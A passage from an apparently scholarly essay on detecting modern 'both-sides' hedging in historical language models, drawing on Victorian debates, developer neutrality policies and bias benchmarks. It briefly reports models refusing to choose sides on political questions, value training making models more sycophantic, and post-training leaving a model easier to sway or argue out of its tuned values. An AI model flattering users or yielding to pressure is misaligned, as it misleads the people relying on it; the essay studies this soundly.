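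Nearly all the arguments Lindley recites are the company's. He presents Mrs Carlill's side mostly as his own reasoning, much as Macaulay presents his own side in his review of Gladstone. Lindley introduces the company's points with phrases such as "it is said" and "it has been argued". Out of context, these look like a chat assistant's vague attributions, but everyone in court knew he meant the company's case.

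The judges did leave open how long the protection lasted, which the advertisement did not say. Lindley preferred a reasonable time after use, while Lord Justice Bowen thought it lasted only as long as the customer went on using the ball. Bowen saw no need to settle the difference, because Mrs Carlill fell ill while still using hers and would win on either reading. A judge could decline to decide a point that did not affect the result, whereas the modern assistant's reply on capital punishment declines to decide the question the user asked.

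### The judge who leaves it to the jury

At the end of a jury trial, the judge summed up the evidence and arguments on both sides, explained the law, and left the verdict to the jury. This summing-up is closer to the assistant's both-sides framing than any other form used in sermons or courts.

In 1885 the journalist W. T. Stead defended himself at the Old Bailey, where he was on trial over the abduction of Eliza Armstrong, a girl of thirteen whom he had arranged to buy to expose child prostitution. In *Mr. Justice Henry Charles Lopes’ Summing-up*, the judge praised Stead's speech as one of the most impressive that anyone present could have heard, but added that he disagreed with much of it. He told the jurors he was sure they would give the speeches "their proper weight". He left the decision to them, though they could hardly have missed which way he leaned.

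Jurors were not free to answer as they liked, either. In 1804 Francis Smith was tried at the same court for shooting a man in white clothes whom he had taken for a ghost. According to *The Hammersmith Ghosts*, the Lord Chief Baron went through the evidence for the prosecution and for the prisoner, and the jury returned a verdict of manslaughter after more than an hour. He refused to accept it and told them that if they believed the evidence, they must find Smith guilty as charged. The jury then convicted him of murder. The judge at a Bedfordshire murder trial in 1868 gave the jury more choice. According to the newspaper account on Bedford Borough Council's *The Round Green Murder Trial*, he told them that they might find the prisoner not guilty, guilty of manslaughter or guilty of murder.

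The burden of proof in these trials also differed from today's. Until the House of Lords ruled otherwise in 1935, English judges commonly told juries that once the Crown had proved a killing, the prisoner had to show accident or provocation. A model with a cutoff of 1913 or 1930 should have learned this older rule.

### An opponent, a burden and someone to decide

The table sets out the parts that these forms share.

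| Form | Who is the opponent? | Who must prove the case? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sermon | An objector whom the preacher describes | Whately: whoever challenges the established position; Broadus: whoever makes an assertion | The preacher, under Scripture |
| Common-law pleading | The other party, by name | Usually whoever asserts the disputed fact | The jury on fact, the judges on law |
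| Judgment | The losing party | Usually the party making the claim | The judge |
| Summing-up | The prosecution or the prisoner | Mainly the prosecution | The jury |

These parts can survive in an answer that gives no verdict. Suppose a historical model replied to the question about capital punishment like this, in another invented passage:

> If you are satisfied that the fear of the gallows restrains the murderer, you will retain it. If the returns leave you in doubt, then those who ask for a man's life have not made out their case, and you will say so.

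The speaker takes no side, as in the earlier invented answer telling every man to consult his own conscience. But this speaker says who must prove what and which conclusion follows from each finding. A model could have learned that from a judge's address to a jury. The earlier answer includes no burden of proof and no question of fact that might settle the matter.

That difference is of some use, but a tester should not treat a missing burden of proof as a sign of modern training. Askew's columns of pros and cons have no burden of proof and no one to decide between the sides, yet they are as authentic as Lindley's writing.

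## Where trained both-sides framing comes from and how it enters a historical model

Askew left out verdicts because he was compiling a handbook for debaters of every party, whereas a chat assistant leaves them out largely because its developer wants it to. AI companies now publish rules for answering contested questions, and some measure how well their models follow them. A historical model can learn such a rule even if its makers never chose it, because the modern model that writes or judges its training examples may have already learned it.

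### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October, OpenAI (2025) told its models to take an objective point of view by default. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, a model should follow the evidence. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and differing cultural views "without taking a stance". Where a topic has several significant positions, it should give the strongest arguments for each, with more space for those that are more widely accepted and better supported by evidence.

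OpenAI makes exceptions to this default. The model should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint. OpenAI justifies the default by arguing that forming opinions is part of a person's autonomy, and that an assistant should help humanity without shaping it. It admits that the principle may be controversial, because models may stay neutral on matters that some people consider immoral. Mill would have approved of giving each side its strongest arguments, but he wanted to hear them from people who believed them.

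OpenAI has revised the document more than once since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a text reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company dropped most of its detailed advice on style but kept objectivity as one of its firmer rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. For a historical model, the current text matters less than the policy in force when the modern model that served as judge was trained.

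The makers of talkie used Anthropic's Claude models, so Anthropic's policy affects talkie more directly. In a 2025 account of its work on political even-handedness, Anthropic quotes character traits that it uses in training. One, written in Claude's voice, describes Claude's role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". Anthropic calls the process experimental and revises the traits regularly. It also publishes a constitution that states the values it wants Claude to have. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) cites that constitution and the Model Spec in saying that people now expect models to show traits such as neutrality.

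### How developers measure balance

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from different political positions and with different amounts of heat. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades every reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
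- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

Much good period writing would score badly on this test. Huxley would lose marks for writing "For my part", and Macaulay would lose them for stating Gladstone's case only to refute it. Refusing to answer also lowers a model's score. The safest reply covers both sides, attributes the opinions to other people and includes none of the model's own.

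OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower on bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate its standard did not score zero. Most of the bias appeared in replies to emotionally charged questions, so a model that balances a calm question may still give a biased reply to an angry one. The scores measure departures from balance, not how often a reply calls the question complex or ends without a verdict, so a tester cannot turn them into a rate of both-sides framing.

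Anthropic uses a different design, called Paired Prompts. It gives a model requests on the same topic from opposing political positions and checks whether it answers both sides equally well and equally willingly. That comparison alone would not penalise a partisan reply, because a model that wrote equally forceful essays for and against a tariff, as a college debater could, would have treated both users alike.

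Models' behaviour also differs from their developers' policies. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, using prompts aimed at more than 100 statements in the developers' own specifications and using models to judge the replies. It found gaps of up to 20 per cent. A developer who wants to know what a judge model will reward should therefore test it on period questions as well as read its maker's policy.

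### The parts of a trained answer

The specimen below is an invented reply to the question of whether the state should make vaccination compulsory, which Askew also covered.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Opening remark on complexity | Compulsory vaccination is a complex issue on which thoughtful people disagree. |
| First unnamed camp | Supporters argue that it protects the whole community, including people too ill to be vaccinated. |
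| Second unnamed camp, at equal length | Critics argue that it overrides personal liberty and takes a private decision away from parents. |
| Appeal to the reader's own values | Where you come down will depend on how you weigh public safety against individual freedom. |
| No decision | The reply ends here. |

The opening and the appeal to values would fit almost any dispute with the nouns changed. Only the two middle sentences contain arguments, and each has fifteen words, whereas Askew's paired points differ in length.

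Real replies don't always have every part. In the 2025 Model Spec, one approved answer on affirmative action contains a remark that the topic is complex, a sentence each for proponents and critics, and then a request for the user's opinion. The approved answer on taxing the wealthy has no opening remark. It first states the benefits of higher taxes as plain facts, which is closer to Askew's manner, and introduces "proponents" and "opponents" only later. It ends with the statement that tax policy involves balancing revenue, economic effects and society's values.

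Another approved answer, about whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, ends with conditional advice. Adoption can be fulfilling for someone who wants to give a dog a home, while a breeder may suit someone who needs a hypoallergenic animal. This is a little like the judge telling a jury what follows from each finding, except that the advice depends on what the owner wants rather than on what the jury decides happened. A tester who sees an "if" in a historical model's answer should check whether it introduces a question of fact or a preference.

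### How a judge's preference becomes a model's habit

In preference tuning, the size of a judge's influence depends on how far apart it scores the answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this kind of training approximates:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × score) / Z

The score is the judge's rating of the answer, β sets how strongly training follows the score, and Z makes the probabilities of all answers to the request add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model suspends judgment on capital punishment in 20 per cent of its answers and gives a verdict in the rest. The judge scores every answer without a verdict higher than every answer with one, always by the same amount. If β times that amount is 1, the share without a verdict rises to about 40 per cent, and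 if it is 2, to about 65 per cent.

Modern contamination can consist of authentic period forms that appear too often. In this example the model could already suspend judgment, and it may have learned to from period sources. Every answer that does so might resemble one of Askew's entries or the polite end of a debate. But if the share of such answers rose from 20 to 65 per cent, the judge would account for 45 in every hundred answers, and nobody could identify them.

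Arora and colleagues studied what else changes when training rewards one trait. They used a language model to list the values expressed in four public collections of preference data, where each request has a preferred and a rejected reply. For each of 15 values, including fairness and open-mindedness, they selected pairs in which only one reply expressed the value and trained eight models from three families to favour that reply. They then collected responses to 6,360 prompts on 212 political issues, with positive, negative and neutral framings. Rewarding one value also increased the expression of related values, and sometimes of contrasting ones. Training on any of the 15 values made the models more validating and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please the user. Training a historical model with a judge that rewards only helpfulness could likewise change how it handles disagreement,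 though these experiments used modern models.

Their data also give some reason to doubt that ordinary preferences explain both-sides framing. When only one reply in a pair expressed open-mindedness, the original judges preferred that reply 2,977 times and rejected it 2,849 times (51 to 49 per cent). For fairness the figures were 6,286 and 6,132. Open-mindedness is not the same as declining to decide, and human annotators confirmed the open-mindedness label in only 78 per cent of the examples they checked. Still, if judges generally and strongly preferred balanced replies, these counts would probably have been less even. The modern habit may come more from deliberate policies like OpenAI's.

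Judges can also be biased in ways that nobody intended. Christian and colleagues examined ten reward models, which are language models that developers have retrained to score answers. They had each model score every word or word-piece in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships. One developer had built a reward model on each with the same preference data, and the highest-scoring answers were forms of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. The researchers traced the difference to the base models and found it hard to train away.

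One-word answers are very different from an essay on capital punishment, and Claude Sonnet, which judged talkie, was not among these reward models. Still, the finding lends some support to Levine and colleagues' plan to use historical base models as judges for later versions of talkie. If judges inherit the leanings of their base models, a historical judge should introduce more preferences from old books and fewer from the web.

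### Through the question, the answer or the judge

Levine and colleagues rejected ready-made instruction data for talkie because it would bring in modern knowledge, modern style and modern expectations of a chat assistant. They built a three-stage pipeline instead.

1. They made pairs of request and answer from etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of poems and fables, and tuned the base model on them.
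2. They generated prompts that asked talkie to summarise documents, answer direct questions and continue conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its replies, and preference tuning made the better ones more likely. On prompts kept out of training, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They had talkie converse with Claude Opus 4.6, selected among the resulting chats, and tuned talkie on the selection to smooth out its conversation.

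The answers in the period manuals probably introduced little modern both-sides framing. Etiquette books give directions and dictionaries give definitions, so if anything, training on them would have made talkie answer firmly.

In the preference tuning, talkie wrote the replies and Claude Sonnet could influence them only by choosing among them. Levine and colleagues report its ratings for following instructions but no figures for balance. However, a verdict or a survey of arguments can each answer a question about whether to abolish capital punishment, and a model trained to inform people without challenging their beliefs may prefer the survey. The size of this effect would depend on how many prompts raised disputed questions, and the tasks Levine and colleagues list do not suggest that many did.

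There is better evidence that the judge changed the form of the answers. After this stage, a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie wrote in listicles, the numbered or bulleted articles common on the web. Levine and colleagues mention this as an example of modern influence. But old books such as Askew's also contain numbered points, so the judge may have increased the use of a form the model had already learned.

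In the final chats, Claude Opus could have introduced modern balance through its turns, for instance by asking talkie to consider other perspectives. The selection of which chats to keep could also have favored agreeable or even-handed replies. If talkie learned only from its own turns, as is usual in this kind of tuning, Opus did not write the answers it learned from.

Both-sides framing can enter GPT-1900 more directly, because modern models wrote the answers from which it learned to converse. Those answers could contain the complete modern form, from the remark on complexity to the appeal to values. For one version, the developer removed strong opinions and political positions. That filtering would favour the modern form even if the modern models had sometimes given verdicts, because verdicts were the most likely to be removed.

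Luo and colleagues tried to close this route when they trained TypewriterLM. Each answer may use only words from a source passage published before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". An automatic check discards answers that break this rule, though it allows limited changes such as different word endings and corrected scanning errors. The check is a strong guard against modern vocabulary, but it cannot stop an answer from omitting part of the passage. For example, a writer might report that some people think hanging hardens the crowd and others think it restrains the murderer, and then come out in favour of hanging. An answer that kept the two opinions but dropped the writer's conclusion would use only permitted words.

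Luo and colleagues used a language model to rank the candidate answers for quality and for how well they stood alone, and kept the best 1,000. This ranking might favor two-sided summaries over replies that make sense only as part of a quarrel. Claude Opus then wrote a question for each answer, and people reviewed the questions for historical coherence and leaked knowledge. If Opus asks for "the case for the gallows" whenever a passage is partisan, TypewriterLM may learn to take sides only when asked, even if the answers are authentic.

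For a larger set, Luo and colleagues tuned their own base model to write the questions, using the first 1,000 pairs as examples. They paired its questions with more period-based answers, and a judge model kept the 287,860 pairs it rated coherent. Through the examples, some of Opus's way of asking questions carries over into the larger set.

They also added 30 dialogues to one version of the smaller set. Half came from catechisms and literary exchanges by writers such as Lucian and Dickens. The other half came from debates of 1853 to 1864 in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, and used the speeches word for word as the model's replies. A catechism has a settled answer to each question, and a member of Parliament usually speaks for or against something, so these dialogues should encourage the model to give verdicts. But they make up only 3 per cent of the 1,030 examples in that version.

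The table shows where modern both-sides framing could enter at each step. None of these developers has published a measurement of how much entered this way.

| Model and step | Through the question? | Through the answer? | Through the judge or selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, period manuals | Possibly, in the wording of requests | Unlikely | No judge reported |
| talkie, preference tuning | Possibly, in the generated prompts | No, talkie wrote the replies | Yes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
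| talkie, final chats | Yes, Claude Opus 4.6 | Indirectly, in response to Opus | Yes, in the choice of chats |
| GPT-1900, conversations | Possibly | Yes, modern models | Yes, where the developer removed opinions |
| TypewriterLM, 1,000 pairs | Yes, Claude Opus | Yes, in what an answer keeps or omits | Yes, a judge model ranked answers |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 pairs | Indirectly, through the first set | Yes, in what an answer keeps or omits | Yes, a judge model filtered pairs |
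| TypewriterLM, Hansard dialogues | Possibly, in how they frame a speech | No, the replies are verbatim | Possibly, in the choice of debates |

### An audit of talkie's values

*Timeo Danaos* (2026), by an independent researcher, reports two tests of the conversational version of talkie on the Catholic Church's relation to liberal democracy. According to the study's first version, dated 7 May 2026 and since revised, talkie's answers judged that relation by standards the Church adopted only after the Second Vatican Council of 1962 to 1965. The answers moved away from that judgment under a series of Socratic questions. The researcher concludes that preference tuning had put modern values into the model and that patient questioning could get past them.

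The tests give a reason to suspect modern influence on one topic, but they cannot establish how common that influence is. They also concern the content of a model's judgment, whereas both-sides framing concerns whether the model gives a judgment at all. For example, a model could state an anachronistic view of the Church with complete confidence.

Preference tuning may also not have been the source. The researcher argues that the modern standard could not come from training text published before 1931, but Levine and colleagues acknowledge that talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some later text therefore leaked into its pretraining data, and that text could have included discussions of the Church. A favourable view of the Church and democracy is also not exclusively modern, since Catholic liberals such as Montalembert and Lord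 Acton defended constitutional government in the nineteenth century. Running the same questions on the base model would help to separate these explanations.

The change under questioning is also hard to interpret. It may have revealed an older view beneath the modern one, or talkie may simply have changed its answer because the questioner persisted. In *Talkie May 1 Retrospective*, the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) reports experiments with 30 Victorian multiple-choice questions. When the prompt cited a committee as an authority, the conversational version changed its answer on 11 questions (37 per cent), and the base model on 4 (13 per cent). These numbers are too small for a firm estimate, but they suggest that post-training made talkie easier to sway.

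*Timeo Danaos* also describes a modern influence outside the model. Qwen3Guard, a moderation program, flagged the correction of talkie's error but let the error itself pass. If such a filter, which acts on text the model has already written, blocks partisan answers more often than balanced ones, a tester who uses the filtered service will see more balance than the model produced, even if training did not push the model toward balance.

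## Choosing questions that were open then, open now, both or neither

Capital punishment, the running example so far, is a poor test question because Askew gave both sides of it in 1899 and a modern assistant probably would too. A tester learns much more from questions that period writers and modern assistants treat differently.

The tester has to classify each question twice, once for the period and once for today. A question was open in the period if ordinary publications argued more than one side of it. It is open now if modern assistants usually survey the sides without giving a verdict. A question that fails either test counts as settled for that time.

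The table sorts some candidate questions for a British model whose training text ends in 1913. Slavery appears twice because its place depends on the date. An asterisk marks a question whose modern placing is a guess, which a tester should check first.

| | Contested by modern assistants | Settled by modern assistants |
|---|---|---|
| **Open in period print** | Higher taxes on the rich; immigration; the truth of Christianity; capital punishment\*; vivisection\*; free trade\* | Compulsory vaccination; slavery, before abolition; votes for women\*; marriage with a deceased wife's sister\*; colonial rule\* |
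| **Settled in period print** | Abortion; euthanasia; a parent's right to strike a child\* | Slavery, after abolition; whether the Earth is flat; whether tall people may play sports |

### Evidence that a question was open

Debate manuals are the easiest place to start. Askew included only subjects likely to interest "any considerable section of the public", and the 1899 edition of his manual covers every question in the upper row except slavery. It also has no entry on abortion or euthanasia. It has an entry on corporal punishment in schools, so a tester who wants a settled question has to ask about punishment by parents, because English judges upheld a parent's right to punish a child moderately.

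Askew admitted that his choice of subjects was somewhat arbitrary, so other sources should confirm it. On vivisection, Hadwen and Eastham (1907), in *Should Vivisection be Abolished?*, argued the question before an audience. Both were medical men, and an anti-vivisection society sold the debate for a penny. On vaccination, Arthur Wollaston Hutton, in *The Vaccination Question*, an open letter of 1894 to the Home Secretary, mentions a London club that put it in a class with politics, religion and Wagner. (He is not the Hutton who described the Metaphysical Society.)

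Hansard is a source for the debate over votes for women. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) analyses 6,531 speeches related to suffrage and compares the reasoning of supporters and opponents. Hansard is better for dating a dispute than for measuring opinion, because it records only people who sat in Parliament, and no woman could stand for election until 1918.

Indexes need more care because they can list disputes that were already settled. The Carnegie Library of Pittsburgh's *Debate Index* has a heading for marriage with a deceased wife's sister, which Parliament legalised in 1907. The same index has a heading for the Declaration of London, a naval agreement of 1909, so it was still listing the marriage question at least two years after British law had settled it. Successive editions of one manual are better evidence of when a question was open. The 1911 rewriting of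 Askew's book added more than twenty subjects and dropped several that were no longer of interest.

### Evidence that a question is contested now

Developers' policies give a first indication of which questions are open now. OpenAI's Model Spec treats euthanasia as contested and slavery as settled, and it warns against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. Its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The approved answer is yes, and remarking that perspectives differ counts as a violation.

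In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says Claude should by default keep its opinions on abortion to itself, and describes religion as a subject on which reasonable people disagree. In its account of political even-handedness, Anthropic adds gun control and immigration to the topics on which Claude should not take sides. But in the constitution Anthropic also condemns deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, so we can't assume Claude will hedge on every moral question.

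Actual replies are better evidence than policies. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) includes a reply in which Claude declines to take a position on abortion, calling it a "complex and deeply personal issue that reasonable people disagree on". The form of the question matters here because the prompts in that study could offer "neutral" as a permitted answer.

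In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) told nine models to choose between two positions on disputed issues. The full set had 107 issues. Claude Opus 4 still refused to choose 37.8 per cent of the time on abortion and 83.3 per cent of the time on gun control. The refusals almost disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even when the two sides were balanced. On school vaccine mandates, every model that took the full test chose the position in favour of the mandate every time.

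A forced choice can make a question look more settled than it is. The models chose medical aid in dying 98.9 per cent of the time on average and chose against the death penalty 82 per cent of the time, although OpenAI's policy is to take no stance on euthanasia in ordinary conversation. A tester should let the modern assistant answer in the same free form as the historical model. This is particularly important for compulsory vaccination, because an assistant that always picks the mandate in a forced choice might still hedge in a free-form reply.

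Even on moral questions, hedging is far from universal. In *Time Machine Experiments*, GPT-5.5 completed sentences adapted from old opinion surveys and avoided taking a position in 94 of 300 attempts.

*IssueBench* (2025) shows one way to measure this on a large scale. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates drawn from real requests for writing help, and classifies the stance of each reply as for, against or neutral. A tester needs far fewer prompts, and could put each question to the assistant fifty times in varied wordings. As an illustrative rule, a question counts as contested if at least 70 per cent of the replies give no verdict, and as settled if fewer than 10 per cent give none. The tester discards anything in between. The assistant should be the one that wrote or judged the historical model's training examples, which for talkie means Claude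 Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Settled then, contested now

Abortion is the most useful question in the table. In England, an 1861 Act made procuring a miscarriage a felony punishable by penal servitude for life, and writers who mentioned abortion in general print usually condemned it. A historical model therefore has few period examples of text that gives equal space to supporters and critics of a woman's freedom to end a pregnancy.

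Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of answers shaped by modern post-training give both sides of this question, and 5 per cent of answers that follow period writing do. If both origins are equally likely beforehand, a two-sided answer raises the probability of a modern origin to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92 per cent. A similar calculation gave 53 per cent for capital punishment. The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. If it were 20 per cent, the probability would fall to 75 per cent.

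Relying on this cell is open to a serious objection, because a model can carry a form of argument from one subject to another. A model trained on hundreds of paired arguments about vaccination and the tariff might produce a pair about abortion even though no compiler of the time printed one. Its balance would then still come from period text, and the lack of precedent would reflect what period editors were willing to publish. Asking the base model the same question can help to show whether this has happened.

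The question also has to belong clearly to its category. Doctors and theologians of the period argued about whether a surgeon might sacrifice an unborn child to save its mother. A model asked whether abortion is ever right could draw on that dispute, so the tester should ask about a healthy woman who does not want the child.

Euthanasia is a weaker choice. Samuel Williams published an essay in favour of it in 1870, and legislators in Ohio considered a bill in 1906. In *Time Machine Experiments*, the historical model's verdicts on euthanasia, and on striking a child who misbehaves, varied between attempts. This variation differs from balance within an answer, because a model that approves in one reply and condemns in the next may be reproducing two groups of partisan writers who saw little merit in each other's case.

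### Open then, settled now

On votes for women, modern training is likely to have the opposite effect. An assistant asked whether women should vote will probably say yes, as OpenAI's rule against false neutrality would require. A historical model that has learned this response will say yes without qualification to a question that period writers still disputed. Someone who looks for contamination only in hedged answers will miss it.

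Another set of invented numbers shows how this changes the evidence.

| Answer on votes for women | Period model | Modern post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 60% | 10% |
| Flatly in favour | 25% | 85% |
| Flatly against | 15% | 5% |

With equal starting odds, a flat yes here raises the probability of a modern origin to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.25), or about 77 per cent. A two-sided answer lowers it to about 14 per cent, so balance is evidence of a period origin on this question, although it was evidence of a modern one on abortion.

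Mixing the two kinds of question can hide contamination. Suppose half the questions in a test are like abortion and half are like votes for women. On the same figures, a model that followed its period would give both sides in 5 per cent of answers to the first half and 60 per cent to the second, an average of 32.5 per cent. A fully contaminated model would do so in 60 and 10 per cent, an average of 35 per cent. The averages are almost the same, so results for each cell need to be kept separate.

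A flat yes on women's suffrage is still weaker evidence than a balanced answer on abortion, because many period writers were convinced suffragists. The reasons given may help, since a suffragist of 1910 might appeal to taxation without representation, as Brookings and Ringwalt's affirmative did. An answer that treats the matter as too obvious to argue is more suspicious. The tester can also choose questions on which the modern verdict was rare in print, such as whether Britain should leave India altogether. Askew has an entry on Indian home rule, but that meant self-government within the empire.

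A balanced answer to a question open in both eras shows almost nothing about whether the balance is modern or period, but the details of its form can still be informative. Questions settled in both eras serve as a control. If a model presents two sides on whether the Earth is flat, the prompt may encourage balance, or post-training may have taught the habit so crudely that the model applies it to everything. The tester should find the cause before interpreting the model's other answers.

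### Consensus, controversy and silence

In *The Uncensored War*, his 1986 book on American news coverage of Vietnam, the journalism historian Daniel Hallin divided public discussion into three spheres that are useful for thinking about settled questions. In the sphere of consensus, journalists assume that everyone agrees and feel free to take sides. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, they owe both parties a fair hearing. They ignore or ridicule views in the sphere of deviance. Subjects move between the spheres as opinion changes.

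Askew's entries fall within the sphere of legitimate controversy, or at least within the boundary he drew for it. He omits both slavery and abortion, but the two cases differ. By 1899 hardly anyone in Britain would have defended slavery, so there was no debate to print. Abortion had defenders, but the subject was disreputable and the act was a crime. He also omits questions that nobody had yet asked, such as whether cities should shelter illegal immigrants from federal officers. These do not belong in the table, because there was no period habit for a model to depart from.

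Hallin's scheme fits the nineteenth century imperfectly. He had in mind a few large news organisations addressing most of the public, whereas Victorian readers chose among party newspapers, denominational magazines and radical weeklies. Writers could question the truth of Christianity in a freethinking magazine but not in a parish magazine. The spheres also describe what journalists treated as debatable, which may differ from what their readers privately thought.

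### Open to whom, when and where

People outside respectable print often disagreed with what it treated as settled. Enslaved people thought slavery was wrong before Parliament abolished it. Advocates of contraception risked prosecution, and Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant stood trial in 1877 for republishing a pamphlet on the subject. A historian of opinion has to account for such people. A tester can give them less weight, because a model learns from what was printed and survived in the corpus, which contains few examples of dissent that was rarely printed. Those few examples could still lead a model to give a two-sided answer, so one such answer on abortion cannot prove contamination.

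Whether a question was open depends as much on the date as on the speaker. Luo and colleagues compare models with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930, and several British disputes opened or closed between those years.

| Question in Britain | By 1875 | By 1913 | By 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for women | Open | Open | Mostly settled, after the Acts of 1918 and 1928 |
| Marriage with a deceased wife's sister | Open | Mostly settled, after the Act of 1907 | Settled |
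| Free trade | Mostly settled | Open again, after Chamberlain's campaign of 1903 | Open |
| Whether slavery is wrong | Settled | Settled | Settled |

A flat yes to women's suffrage is thus more suspicious from TypewriterLM, with its cutoff of 1913, than from talkie-1930. But the cutoff isn't the only factor, because a model is also trained on books from earlier decades, and most of talkie's training text about suffrage may date from before 1918. Underwood and colleagues cite the historian Benjamin Breen's finding that training on nineteenth-century text does not necessarily give a model one coherent point of view in time. The safest questions are those that stayed in the same cell throughout the decades that supply most of the corpus.

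Whether a question was open also depended on the country. Southern American writers defended slavery in print until the Civil War, a generation after Parliament had abolished it in most of the empire. Like Askew's, an early twentieth-century Australian collection of pros and cons covers vivisection, compulsory vaccination and women's suffrage, but it also treats a "White Australia" and the appointment of state governors from Britain as debatable. A model trained on English from several countries may combine disputes that never took place in the same country.

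A modern model's suggestions about which questions were open in 1900 need checking against period sources. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models imitate period style well but exaggerate the ways in which old prose departs from modern norms, for instance by making female characters too pious. A model with that tendency might also exaggerate how much people agreed in 1900.

### How to word the questions

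A prompt's wording can undo a careful choice of subject. Kocur gave two of the Polish models the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, while the larger one imitated a population study and made up contradictory figures. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led the larger model to write a birth notice. A phrase with a long history in print can lead a model to reproduce the genre it came from, including that genre's usual conclusion.

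Modern phrases carry a similar risk with a conversational model, since they may resemble the requests used to train it as an assistant. The table lists some replacements.

| Wording to avoid | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Do you support a woman's right to choose? | It is the slogan of one modern side. | Should the law allow a healthy woman deliberately to end a pregnancy because she does not want the child? |
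| Was colonialism justified? | It looks back on the empire from outside. | Should England grant home rule to India? |
| What are the arguments about vivisection? | It asks for a survey. | Should Parliament forbid vivisection? |
| Is vaccination safe? | It asks for a fact. | Should the State compel parents to have their children vaccinated? |
| Is genocide wrong? | The word dates from 1944. | Leave it out, or describe the act. |

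*Time Machine Experiments* screened its questions by similar rules. Each question had to make sense both before 1930 and today, and had to ask for an evaluation, which ruled out questions about facts, personal habits and predictions. The paper replaced "the birth control movement", which a present-day reader might not recognise as a campaign of the 1930s, with a description of married couples limiting the number of their children. It also tested the wordings on the historical model, which answered a question about "to end a pregnancy" as if the phrase meant giving birth, so "deliberately" had to be added. Without that test, the study might have recorded favourable remarks about motherhood as views on abortion.

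Each question needs more than one wording. Triedman and Shmatikov used six versions of each question and reversed the order of the two positions in half of them, because a model may favour whichever comes first. For a test of balance, the versions should neither forbid a neutral answer nor ask for one, and should name the country if the dispute was local. The tester should choose the wordings and each question's place in the table before seeing any of the historical model's answers. Otherwise, the tester might decide that a question was settled in 1900 only because the model's reply seemed suspiciously balanced.

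## Building a baseline from period question-and-answer writing

After choosing and wording the questions, a tester needs a period baseline to show how people of the time answered them. This is a sample of authentic period texts, matched to the test questions, that shows how often and in what ways writers balanced opposing views. Essays and debate manuals are the easiest texts to collect, but they make a poor comparison for a chat answer. Askew chose subjects because people disagreed about them, and a reviewer for a quarterly had many pages to fill. A chat user wants a fairly short reply to a specific question. Period writers produced a great many such replies, and most of them give only one view.

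### Schoolbooks and examinations

A secular catechism taught a subject through set questions and answers. The first question in the *Catechism of British Biography* is "What is Biography?" The answer is a history of notorious people, or of celebrated people whose learning, piety or valour makes them examples to imitate. The definition therefore also taught pupils whom to admire. The author complains in the preface that earlier books on the subject were too long to memorise.

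The best-known book of this type was Richmal Mangnall's *Historical and Miscellaneous Questions*, which first appeared in 1798 and had gone through 84 editions by 1857. Elizabeth Missing Sewell remembered learning its lessons on mythology and the English Constitution by heart as a schoolgirl. UK RED, a database of reading experiences, dates her schooldays to about 1830.

Answers written for memorising leave little room for rival opinions, and pupils could shorten them further. In *Who was the 'monster king'?*, the V&A describes a booklet of history questions based on Oliver Goldsmith's history of England. Beside a question about why Caesar invaded Britain, someone has pencilled "It appeared an easy conquest." This answer leaves out Caesar's wish to extend his fame, which Goldsmith had also mentioned.

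Older candidates had to argue for an answer. In a civil service examination of 1892, digitised by the National Library of New Zealand, candidates had to say whether the Revolution of 1688 was a mere coup d'état. They were told to "Discuss the question, and prove your answer from history," so the examiners wanted a verdict as well as a discussion.

### Answers to correspondents

Many magazines and newspapers printed replies to readers' letters. Irish Media History's *Questions and answers/advice and information columns* (2016) describes successful columns in Ireland, many full of advice on removing stains. Editors also told readers how to behave. Papers Past's *When Love Was Indelicate* reprints a reply from the London Journal, probably from the 1850s: "Ada must not enter into any tender engagement without consulting her parents." The editor adds that society is full of well-bred adventurers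 and says nothing in favour of Ada's suitor.

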